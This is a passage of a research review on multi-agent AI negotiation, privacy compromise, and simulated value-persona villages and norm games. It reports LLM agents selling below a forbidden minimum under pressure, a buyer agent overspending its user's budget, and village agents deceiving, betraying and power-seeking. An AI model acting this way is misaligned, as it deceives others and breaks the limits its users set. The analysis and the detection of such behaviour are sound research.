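Every person in the photo has an ELVIRA agent, which holds the user's preferred audience and the user's ranking of Schwartz's four broad groups of values. A pair of numbers defines an audience. Under the policy ⟨2, 6⟩, viewers can be at most two links away from the user (friends and friends of friends), and every link between them must have a closeness of at least 6. The options are each person's preferred audience and one compromise that differs from all of them, with the photo either intact or partly blurred or cropped.

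An agent computes s = u × v for each option. The utility u depends on who would see the photo. Each viewer's weight is their closeness divided by their distance, so a good friend counts more than a friend's acquaintance. A viewer the user wanted adds to u if the option includes them and subtracts if it leaves them out. An unwanted viewer adds to u if the user would rather overshare than undershare, and subtracts if the user would rather undershare.

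The number v measures how well the option fits the user's values.

| Group of values | An option promotes it if |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | it is a compromise that nobody asked for |
| Conservation | it is the most private option |
| Self-transcendence | it is another person's preferred audience |
| Self-enhancement | it is the user's own preferred audience, or it raises the user's utility |

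The user's highest-ranked group is worth 4 points and the others are worth 3, 2 and 1. To score an option, the agent adds the points for groups that the option promotes and subtracts the points for groups that it demotes.

In an example from Mosca and Such, Kay uploads a photo that also shows Dan and Zoe. Kay prefers the audience ⟨3, 6⟩, Dan ⟨2, 6⟩ and Zoe ⟨2, 8⟩, the most private of the three. Zoe ranks self-enhancement first, then conservation, self-transcendence and openness. Choosing Zoe's audience promotes her top two groups of values and demotes the other two, so her score for it is v = 4 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 4. Kay's agent adds up everyone's scores for each option and recommends Zoe's, which has the highest total. It also explains to Kay that Kay's own choice lost because it would not have made the others happy or preserved everyone's privacy.

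Adding up scores is the utilitarian rule, and it requires scores that are comparable between users. Because u is a sum over viewers, though, a user with hundreds of close friends can have much larger scores than a user with ten, and so more influence on the total. Multiplying utility by value also gives the wrong sign when an option both lowers a user's utility and goes against their values, since the product of two negative numbers is positive and counts in the option's favour. A later version of ELVIRA makes the score negative in this case.

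Mosca and Such assume that the agents share their scores and accept the option with the highest total rather than bargain, on the grounds that most people in these disputes mean well. In simulated conflicts on three real portions of Facebook, ELVIRA came close to the best possible results for both utility and fit with values. Agents that maximised only one did badly on the other.

To test whether people would accept the recommendations, they recruited 321 participants online and analysed the 233 who passed every attention check. Each participant looked at six photos with descriptions, imagined being one of three people involved, and chose an audience. Participants then saw a recommendation from one of four systems: ELVIRA, a version based only on utility, a version based only on values, or a rule that follows the uploader. Those in the ELVIRA and values-only groups first filled in a 21-item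 Schwartz questionnaire.

People were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those based on utility or on the uploader's choice, but the differences were small (effect sizes of 0.13 and 0.22). The values-only version did about as well as ELVIRA overall. Participants were clearly more satisfied with ELVIRA's messages, but this may be because only ELVIRA gave reasons like those Kay received. The other two people in each dispute were simulated, with randomly generated preferences, so the study did not test whether three real friends would accept the same compromise.

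### Games with points

Language models can both calculate and argue for their users. Researchers mainly set up these arguments by giving the models either tables of points or opposed personas with an open question.

In a scoreable game, each agent has private points for every possible result on every issue. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues applied this design to language models in *Cooperation, competition, and maliciousness* (2024), with a minimum score that each agent needs before it should accept a deal. Points let a researcher calculate what each side gained and whether the agents missed a better deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites early tests of this kind in which models often accepted offers worse for them than an available alternative, and lost track of their goals over several rounds.

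Most such games end in one agreement that settles everything. Professional negotiators told Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, that large negotiations usually proceed through a series of small deals, each of which limits what can happen next. In their benchmark, every player has a list of possible commitments, all unmade at the start. Two players negotiate at a time, and nobody can take back a commitment. The commitments contribute to goals, and the payoff of player n at the end is

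Rₙ = Σ G(g, n) × S(g),

where G(g, n) is how much player n cares about goal g (the number can be negative) and S(g) is how far the players have achieved it. For some goals, S is the fraction of the required commitments that the players have made. For others, it is 1 if they have made all of them and 0 otherwise.

Because the goals are all-or-nothing, the order of deals matters. Suppose three countries, A, B and C, share a fish stock that will recover only if all of them close their fishing grounds. Each country gains 10 if the stock recovers and loses 3 by closing. If A and B agree to close first, each ends up with −3 unless C also closes, in which case all three end up with 7. An agent that considers only the immediate payoff will refuse the first deal. So will an agent that assumes the stock will recover anyway, because it sees closing only as a loss. Once A and B have committed, C can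 ask for something extra before it closes.

Benac and colleagues tested several rules for judging unfinished negotiations, including these two and a more pessimistic one that tolerates temporary losses better. They also tested two learning methods. No rule or method did best in every type of game. The players were planning and learning algorithms rather than language models, and could see one another's preferences. The "real negotiation data" come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise, so they include prepared positions but not what people conceded under pressure.

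The benchmark measures success by how much negotiation adds to the players' total payoff, so gains of 10, 10 and −5 count the same as gains of 5, 5 and 5, even though the player who lost 5 would have done better without negotiation. Points also cannot represent a refusal on principle, such as the one in the trip example.

### Talking until a judge finds agreement

In an open dilemma, which is not scored in points, two agents with opposed personas discuss what to do, and an LLM judge decides whether they have agreed. *Learning to Negotiate* uses such conversations to train a model, aiming to make it better at resolving conflicts.

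The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas. About 30% concern high-stakes professional decisions, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Another 40% concern personal relationships, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating. The rest are about everyday matters, such as a coworker who takes credit for other people's ideas. The personas in each of the 25 pairs have opposed values. In one pair, for example, one persona favours cutting costs and the other maximising quality, and in another, one favours following protocol and the other improvising.

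Both agents also receive a shared objective called Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and keep growing). They are told to propose solutions that increase Collective Agency, fit their own persona and take account of the other agent's aims.

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The software picks a dilemma and a pair of personas, and gives one persona to the model in training (Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model) and the other to a frozen copy of it.
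2. The two agents take turns to speak. To save memory, each sees only the two most recent turns of the dialogue.
3. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have settled on a single concrete plan. The dialogue ends when they have, or after seven turns.
4. If they have agreed, the model in training writes a summary of the solution and the reasons for it. GPT-4o-mini gives the summary a score from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency, which becomes the reward. A dialogue without agreement gets 0.
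5. The software runs eight dialogues for the same dilemma and personas, and compares their rewards.

The comparison uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. If r is the list of eight rewards, dialogue i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the wording of a dialogue more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score depends on the summary, but the researchers apply the learning only to the dialogue that led to it. They consider summarising the easier skill and want to change how the agents negotiate.

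Scoring failure as zero strongly affects the advantages this formula produces. Suppose six dialogues earn 4, one earns 5 and one fails. The mean is 3.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about 0.27 for each ordinary agreement, 0.98 for the best one and −2.57 for the failure. If the failed dialogue had also earned 4, the advantage of each ordinary agreement would have been about −0.38. The same mediocre agreement therefore becomes more likely if another attempt failed and less likely if all of them succeeded.

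Over about 110 hours of training, the rate of agreement on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The model mostly learned to avoid bad results, as the worst score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best was already close to 5 by the middle of training.

The researchers compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a version trained on the same objective without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers to 100 new dilemmas, choosing the better answer in each pair once for Collective Agency and once for conflict resolution. It evaluated each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded inconsistent verdicts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the model named first.

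| Comparison | Collective Agency | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation vs original | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Trained by negotiation vs trained alone | 51.4 | 72.8 |
| Trained alone vs original | 58.0 | 41.8 |

These results are for answers generated with some randomness, as chatbot answers normally are. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the negotiation-trained model beat the original on conflict resolution only 57.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points across three runs, which is hard to distinguish from a tie. On open-ended questions without a conflict, the negotiation-trained model lost to the model trained alone in about 60% of comparisons on Collective Agency.

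As the last row of the table shows, training a model alone on a cooperative-sounding objective made it worse at resolving conflicts. According to *Learning to Negotiate*, the model tended to propose solutions that fitted the objective but were impractical.

### Resolving a conflict or giving in

Training changed the answers in a way that another language model prefers. It is less certain that the agents learned to reconcile opposed values, partly because the values weren't very opposed. The untrained model reached agreement with a copy of itself in about 91% of dialogues, usually within two or three rounds. People with firm, incompatible views about loyalty or justice would presumably take longer to agree.

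Both agents were instructed to increase Collective Agency, and the reward measured only that. A pair can earn 5 out of 5 for a well-written summary even if the agent responsible for quality gives way to the one responsible for costs, but it earns 0 if the quality agent holds out for good reason and time runs out. At the initial agreement rate, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, so a bland agreement would often have received credit just for being an agreement.

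Fast agreement is also poor evidence of better conflict resolution. The model trained alone reached agreement in 1.67 rounds on average, nearly as fast as the model trained by negotiation (1.64) and faster than the original (2.07), yet GPT-5.2 judged it worse than the original at resolving conflicts. The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

One example involves a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent has to protect confidentiality and the other has to get justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession to the authorities. GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for anonymous disclosure, and it does seem more practical. But if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

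Using one model on both sides makes agreement easier still, since the two agents have the same habits and probably the same idea of what a reasonable person would concede. A model trained against its own copy never negotiates with a partner that has a different welfare function. Such differences caused trouble for the separately trained agents of Stastny and colleagues. *Learning to Negotiate* leaves mixed pairs of models to future work. It also doesn't separate the effects of negotiation from those of the dilemmas, the personas or the learning method, so a model that practised the same dilemmas without a partner might have improved as much.

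Haggling over a price is a better test of whether a model is giving in, because each concession costs money. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models, including the 14B version, to buy and sell goods. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the available gains but reduced the number of deals. They were then trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as in *Learning to Negotiate*, with GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent. After this, they closed more deals again but lost some of the increase in their share of the gains.

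The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from a mistaken decision to accept. This makes it plausible, though not proven, that the agents in the dilemmas learned to surrender, since their reward scored every failure to agree as the worst possible result. A direct test would give each persona hidden points and measure how much each side keeps before and after training, ideally against a model that had not had the same training.

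### Who gets the better deal

Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations to study how two different models bargain with each other. Each negotiation involved a single product from a Craigslist or Amazon listing. The buyer had a secret maximum price b and the seller a secret minimum s. If they traded at a price p, the buyer's share of the gains was (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller got the rest. The seller named a price first, and the two agents had up to ten rounds to agree. They sent messages with one tool and made formal offers with another, so no LLM judge had to decide whether they had a deal.

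Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A profitable deal was possible on 400 of them. All the models had the same instructions, which included advice on bargaining, so differences in results came from the models themselves. The table shows the average share of the gains each model captured when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer (%) | Share as seller (%) |
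|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 |

Suppose the seller would accept as little as $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200. Based on the average split of the gains in each pairing, a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about $188 to a seller using o3, while a buyer using o3 would pay about $138 to a seller using DeepSeek-V3. Sellers did better in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price, but the size of this advantage also depended on the model. The seller got 51.5% of the gains when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, compared with 67.7% when o3 did.

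The models differed most in their opening offers. As a seller, o3 began at about three times its minimum price, while the others began at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining room per round, more than any other seller. As a buyer, it conceded the least. It still had the highest agreement rate in both roles, at 98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round and ended its negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. It paid the highest prices and reached agreement least often, in 86.4% of negotiations. An agent that gives in quickly is therefore not necessarily good at reaching agreement. Bergemann and colleagues' explanation is that quick concessions reveal how much the buyer is willing to pay. With only five models, however, it is hard to know which habit caused which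 result, and Flash did reasonably well as a seller.

On the remaining 200 products, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so at least one side would lose from any deal. Most models walked away nearly every time. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their instructions prohibited such sales and required them to check the numbers before deciding. An agent may therefore break a written limit, including one that expresses a user's moral objection, when the other agent applies enough pressure.

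Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a similar failure by a buyer's agent. The user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The same research found that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. This is a percentage of the price rather than of the gains, so it can't be compared directly with the differences in the Yale experiment. If a $1,000 item leaves $100 of gains to divide, a price 2% higher moves $20, or a fifth of the gains, to the seller.

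MIT Sloan reports on a competition at MIT in which participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* says that warmer agents got better outcomes. This need not contradict the Yale results. Warmth is mainly a matter of tone, so a friendly seller can still open by asking for three times its minimum price.

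The two experiments also varied different things. The MIT participants wrote the instructions, while the Yale researchers kept the instructions fixed and changed the model. The model seems to matter more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for real people, the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off. The Yale models all date from 2025, so their ranking is a poor guide to current products, but users will probably continue to have agents of unequal ability.

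This inequality matters for disputes about values as well as prices. If one sibling's agent runs on a much stronger model, the difference between the models may decide whether the funeral is religious or secular, whatever the siblings believe and however strongly they believe it. Simulations such as *Learning to Negotiate* exclude this possibility by giving both personas the same model. That is sensible for studying the values on their own, but it probably makes the outcomes look more balanced than they would be between users who chose or could afford different agents.

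## How the mix of values in a population changes what happens to it

Unlike two agents in a negotiation, who have to deal with each other, agents in a larger population can often choose their partners. The effect of an agent's values then depends on which other agents are in the population. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied this in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, using an older kind of agent, a small program that learns by trial and error and whose values are a reward formula.

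### Learning agents that choose their partners

The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Sixteen agents play for 30,000 rounds. In every round, each agent looks at the others' latest moves, picks one agent as its partner and plays a single game with it. This rule is similar to one in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), where agents rewarded only for their own points still learned to cooperate. Selfish agents tend to choose cooperators because they gain by playing with them, so agents that cooperate get to play more games.

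Tennant and colleagues added agents that want something other than points. Let r be an agent's own points from a game and r′ its partner's. A utilitarian agent learns from the reward

R = r + r′,

so it always earns 2 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. A deontological agent, which follows a rule instead of pursuing a result, learns from

R = −5 if it defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and R = 0 otherwise.

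Two other prosocial types value equality and kindness. Four antisocial types reverse the four prosocial aims. The anti-utilitarian agent, for example, tries to make the total as low as possible. With the selfish agent, that makes nine types. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of every other type, and the researchers ran each population 20 times.

Cooperation was most common, at around 70%, in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. It reached only about 60% where most were deontological, even though the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. Their choice of partners lowered the rate. A deontological agent loses reward only by defecting against a cooperator, so it is safest with a partner that has just defected. The deontological agents therefore learned to choose aggressive partners, which exploited them, and scored fewer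 points than any other type.

The selfish agent mostly defected in nearly every population, but it cooperated about 40% of the time where most agents valued equality. The agents that valued equality were not especially cooperative either, since mutual defection (1 point each) is as equal as mutual cooperation (3 points each).

The problem with the deontological formula appears only when the agent can choose its partner. This failure depends on the details of the formula, which penalizes violations but rewards nothing. An agent that was rewarded for cooperating with cooperators would have a reason to look for them.

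All of these populations had mixed values. Zhang and colleagues, whose village of 25 language-model agents appeared in the first section, mainly studied populations in which every agent had the same value.

### What keeps the village alive

Each villager needs about one unit of resources a day. A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

R = C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and divides it equally, so each worker gets R/n. In words, a factory with few workers runs far below its capacity, six workers bring it to half, and later arrivals add less and less. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to gather in large enough groups without overcrowding. With these numbers, however, one more worker always lowers everybody's share.

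The next table applies the formula to three factories of equal size with a total capacity of 25.

| Arrangement | Total output per day | Share per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 agents spread over three factories | 16.7 | 0.67 |
| 25 agents in one merged factory | 24.9 | 1.00 |
| 6 agents, two in each factory | 5.8 | 0.96 |

If the factories stay separate, production can support only about six agents, whereas a single merged factory can feed nearly everyone. The actual factories differed in capacity, which helps a little because one large factory supports more people than several small ones with the same total capacity. Still, the agents' survival depends heavily on whether the factories merge. When one factory proposes a merger, the workers of both factories each pay into a fund, and the side with more money is more likely to win. If the proposing factory wins, it takes over the other's capacity;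 otherwise, both keep their own. Gifts only move resources around, while a successful attack also removes a resident who needed feeding.

The main measure of success is the village's average population relative to its starting size, which Zhang and colleagues call the normalized area under the population curve, or nAUP:

nAUP = (1/T) Σ Nₜ/N₀,

where Nₜ is the number of residents on day t, N₀ is the number at the start and T is the number of days. A village that stays full for half the run and then dies out scores 0.5, as does one that loses half its residents on the first day and keeps the rest. The score can exceed 1 because agents can create new residents. It counts survivors without regard to how they treat each other.

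### When every agent has the same value

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues gave all 25 agents the same persona, which strengthened or suppressed one of Schwartz's ten values. They ran each version three times with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and compared the population with that of a village whose agents had no personas.

| Value | Strengthened in every agent | Suppressed in every agent |
|---|---|---|
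| Benevolence | Stable population | Rapid collapse |
| Security | Stable population | Rapid collapse |
| Power | Population stays low | Little growth and continued decline |
| Tradition | Slower growth | Brief boom, then a steady level |
| Conformity | Little effect | Little effect |

Strengthening stimulation, the taste for excitement and risk, also kept the population low.

The benevolence result is the least surprising. When the persona strengthened benevolence, agents gave each other small gifts and kept up the relationship. When it suppressed benevolence, agent 9 gave agent 12 a gift to secure an alliance, then later attacked agent 12 and sent the message "Sorry, it's just business."

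This persona tells agents to focus on their own advantage and disregard other people's well-being, so calling it an absence of benevolence is misleading. The collapse shows what actively selfish agents do, and indifferent ones may behave differently. The persona that suppresses security likewise tells agents to embrace uncertainty and even chaos.

Agents did badly whether they valued power or rejected it. Those that valued it attacked their neighbours and tried to take over production. Those that rejected it cared so much about equality that they had little interest in expanding, and they kept giving each other small sums while others starved.

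Tradition may look harmful mainly because the village's rules start it with too little food, so people die if nothing changes. Agents that valued tradition looked after their existing ties and avoided exploring or bringing in new residents, while agents that rejected it were enthusiastic about mergers and reform. Agents that valued tradition would probably do less damage in a village that could already feed itself.

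Whether strengthening tradition helps a village also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of cooperative acts among all acts of cooperation and betrayal was about 0.9 without a persona and 1.0 with tradition strengthened. Equality of wealth rose from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means that everyone has the same amount. Someone who cares more about fairness than about the number of residents might therefore prefer the traditional village.

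Strengthening power lowered the cooperative share to 0.7 and left fewer agents in contact with each other. It also raised output per resident, but this is not clear evidence of an economic benefit. Each worker gets more when fewer people share a factory, so the deaths alone could have raised this figure.

### When only some of the agents have it

These results don't show what happens when users have different values. In a village where every agent wants power, their interests conflict over who gets it, but their values are the same. To study mixed values, Zhang and colleagues varied the prevalence of benevolence, tradition and power personas, meaning the proportion of agents given each one. They tested each persona at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and gave the remaining agents no persona.

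For benevolence and tradition, the trend mostly agreed with the main test. nAUP rose as more agents had the persona that strengthens benevolence, or the one that suppresses tradition. But the changes were uneven. nAUP changed abruptly when around 25% of agents had the persona that suppresses benevolence, and when around 75% had the one that strengthens power. Strengthening benevolence in all agents gave almost twice the nAUP of strengthening it in three quarters of them.

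A low threshold for selfish agents makes sense in a village without police. These villages started with 15 agents rather than 25, so 25% of the population is about four agents. Each agent can attack once a day. If all four did so and won half the time, they would kill the other eleven in less than a week. A population could probably tolerate more selfish members if the victim of a bad deal lost only a few points and could avoid the culprit afterwards.

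The exact percentages are not very reliable. The study tested only five levels of prevalence, so a threshold could lie anywhere in a gap of 25 percentage points, and there were only three runs at each level. Zhang and colleagues define prevalence as each agent's probability of receiving the persona. If the software draws separately for every agent, a village of 15 at 25% will have fewer than two or more than five agents with the persona in nearly a quarter of runs. The thresholds also vary within the paper. A more detailed discussion in the appendix puts the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition near 50%. It places the breaks for power closer to 75%, but also describes nAUP under the power persona as approaching zero at about 50%.

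A separate stability analysis also used mixed villages, in which half of the agents had a persona. The villages started with between 3 and 33 residents. Zhang and colleagues used these runs to estimate how the population tends to change at each size. The estimated change is zero at two sizes. The village tends to return to the larger size after a disturbance, and it tends to die out if it falls below the smaller one. The difference between the two is roughly the number of residents a healthy village can lose before it heads towards collapse.

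| Persona given to half of the agents | Distance (residents) |
|---|---|
| Suppresses tradition | 21.4 |
| None | 19.0 |
| Suppresses power | 11.2 |
| Suppresses benevolence | 5.4 |

How the population changed over time fits this ranking. In villages where half of the agents rejected benevolence or power, deviations from the usual population lasted longer than in ordinary villages. Such slow recovery is a common warning sign that a system is near a tipping point. Where half rejected tradition, deviations faded faster. Zhang and colleagues present these figures as describing their simulations, and caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model.

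Both analyses mix agents that have a persona with ordinary GPT-4o agents, which already lean strongly towards benevolence. Neither places two opposed values in the same village. A direct test of value conflict could, for example, give half of the agents a power persona and the other half a universalism persona, since the two values are opposites in Schwartz's circle. The existing runs are better evidence about how many selfish or reckless members a community can survive than about how communities handle disagreement.

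### How the researchers detected deception and power-seeking

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for seven kinds of behaviour in the logs, including cooperation, betrayal, deception and power-seeking. They divided the logs into three-day stretches and gave GPT-5 definitions with examples. For each instance it found, GPT-5 had to quote the evidence and explain its decision.

The logs contain each agent's private notes as well as its messages, which makes deception easier to identify. An agent counts as deceptive if it knowingly tells others something that contradicts its private notes. Power-seeking means trying to gain control or resources beyond what the agent needs for short-term survival, so an attack by a starving agent counts as self-preservation.

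In one village where agents valued power, agent 15 wrote privately that agent 0 was vulnerable and that attacking it would bring in resources. It then invited agent 0 to join a "guaranteed attack" on agent 13 and attacked agent 0 the same day.

Across the runs, the persona that strengthens power as a value had a correlation of 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. The persona that suppresses it had correlations of −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. Strengthening benevolence helped the village survive, but it was also correlated with more flattery of powerful agents (0.79).

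More oddly, strengthening power was also associated with more cooperation (0.67). This is at least partly because the definition of cooperation includes forming alliances and proposing joint attacks, so two agents who plan to rob a neighbour raise the village's score for cooperative acts.

The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen stretches by hand and found no labelling errors, though a sample that small could contain none even if the true error rate were nearly 10%. They acknowledge that the judge and the agents may share biases.

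Zhang and colleagues describe these behaviours as emerging autonomously, since they changed only the agents' values. But the models did not come up with attacking and lying on their own, because the agents' instructions did a lot to suggest both. The instructions stated that having more money helps in attacks, listed threats among the possible messages, and noted that information passed to others could be true or false. One sample message invited a neighbour to join an attack. The instructions also included an order, in capital letters, to stay in character. The comparison between values is still informative, because agents with different personas had the same instructions and used these options at very different rates.

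### Other models and other mixed populations

Zhang and colleagues repeated the same-value and prevalence tests with Mistral Medium 3, a 2025 model. The scores differed in size, but the effects went in similar directions, and abrupt changes appeared again. They also simulated GPT-4o villages with 100 residents and a total capacity of 100. Strengthening benevolence again led to growth and stability, and suppressing it again led to decline. This larger test covered only benevolence, with three runs for each persona. A third model, Qwen2.5-32B, was given the value questionnaires but was not used in the village simulation. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow a harmful persona less readily or act on it more skilfully.

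In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects in a fishing simulation with seven language models. Agents started with either an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. Each group was all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

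The mix of altruists and selfish agents explained only about 2% of the variation in how long groups lasted, whether fish grew back slowly or quickly. The choice of model explained 6% of the variation with slow regrowth and 28% with fast regrowth. With slow regrowth, groups of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever mix they started with. With fast regrowth, smaller models often did better if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved while the lake was still full of fish.

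Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with simple rule-based agents that copied successful neighbours. Mixed groups of these agents did best when fish grew back quickly, because their agents had more strategies to choose from. Language-model agents don't copy strategies as directly, and their mixed groups had no consistent advantage.

Values probably mattered so much more in the village for two reasons. The village agents reread their persona before every decision, whereas the fishing agents received only an initial belief, which they could revise as they learned. The village also let a selfish agent kill its neighbours, while a selfish fisher did harm mostly by slowly depleting a shared stock. A user's standing instructions to an agent resemble the village persona more than the fishers' initial belief, but few users will deploy their agents anywhere as lawless as the village.

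Differences in values can also help a group when nothing is scarce. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let up to 30 agents talk freely for 25 rounds and then propose rules for their community. Some groups shared one broad kind of value, others had a balanced mix, and control groups had no assigned values. The balanced groups scored highest on a measure that combined depth of conversation, quality of the proposed rules and safety.

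Agents with a single value mostly talked to agents that shared it, and formed clusters with few links between them. Agents that each had two neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, formed more links across clusters. This fits the idea that people disagree more productively when they also have something in common. But the agents had no resource to fight over, and a discussion among people with different outlooks will cover more topics and views anyway. Huang and colleagues call the work exploratory, and they are inconsistent about the limits of diversity. In the abstract they mention instability in extremely varied groups, but in the detailed results they describe scores that rise all the way to the fully balanced groups.

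A mixed population may also be less mixed than its designer intended. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found that more than half of their personas failed to express their assigned values from the start. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) compared agents representing 19 cultures across 18 models and found that every population built on a single model had less diverse values than real people do. Combining several models narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and letting the agents interact pushed them towards consensus. A village designed to be split evenly between two sets of values could therefore become fairly uniform before any conflict arises.

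## How norms form and are enforced among simulated agents

A few selfish agents could ruin Zhang and colleagues' village partly because it had no police. A community without police can still have norms if its members punish offenders themselves, but punishers usually lose something by doing so. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in 1986 with a small computer model called the norms game, which researchers have recently rebuilt with language models.

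### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty agents take turns deciding whether to defect, meaning to break a rule for their own gain. Every agent has two traits, each set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. Boldness is how much risk of being seen the agent will accept, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. On each turn, the computer picks a number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any particular agent will notice a defection. The agent whose turn it is knows S and defects if its boldness is higher than S.

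| Event | Change in points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −2 for the punisher, −9 for the defector |
| An agent punishes a witness who did not punish (second version only) | −2 for the punisher, −9 for the witness |

A defection gives one agent 3 points, but the others lose 19 between them, so everybody does better if nobody defects. Punishment can prevent defection if enough agents take part. Suppose all of them are fully vengeful and one defects when S, the chance that any given agent notices, is ½. On average, nine or ten others notice, and the defector loses about 86 points to their punishments.

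The norm is vulnerable because each punisher loses 2 points, while the whole population, including agents that never punish, benefits if punishment deters later defections. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random changes to their traits. Lenient agents avoid the loss from punishing, so they tend to multiply. Once few agents punish, bold agents multiply as well, and the norm collapses.

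Axelrod ran his model five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm did usually collapse.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod's second version adds a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Here it requires agents to punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. An agent's vengefulness now determines how readily it punishes both defectors and witnesses who fail to punish them.

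With the metanorm, a witness can lose far more by ignoring a defection than by punishing it. If every agent is fully vengeful and the chance of being seen (S) is ½, a witness who does nothing saves 2 points, but about nine of the other 18 agents notice and punish the witness, who loses 81 points. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they ran the model for longer, the norm usually collapsed. One cause is the very low boldness that the norm produces. Agents then defect only if hardly anyone can see them, so hardly anyone can see a witness being lenient either. Because leniency is safe, vengefulness declines and boldness recovers. During long periods without defection, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's points, so it can also drift downwards by chance.

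The same mechanism explains why a greater temptation to defect can strengthen the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost every run. Agents defected more often and more visibly, so leniency remained dangerous.

Other small changes had the opposite effect. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain 3 points from defecting in a round but lose up to 3,078 for being lenient. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic to divide both metanorm payoffs by ten. People may complain about a colleague who arrives late, but they seldom complain as strongly about those who said nothing. With the smaller payoffs, the norm quickly collapsed. It also collapsed almost every time under a different rule for choosing which agents to copy, although that rule fits Axelrod's idea just as well.

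A metanorm can sustain a norm for a while, but how long the norm lasts depends on details that no theory specifies. This is a reason for caution about simulations with language models. They are expensive to run and seldom last more than a few dozen generations, so they may end before a norm collapses.

### The norms game with language models

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had seven GPT-4 agents play Axelrod's game. Each agent's instructions described its boldness and vengefulness in words, for example "5 out of 7". The agents took a test on which an honest attempt earned about 50 points and cheating added about 30. The announced scores revealed who had cheated, and the agents then discussed the results. A speaker could choose who spoke next or give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The reward for cheating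 and both punishment amounts are ten times Axelrod's.

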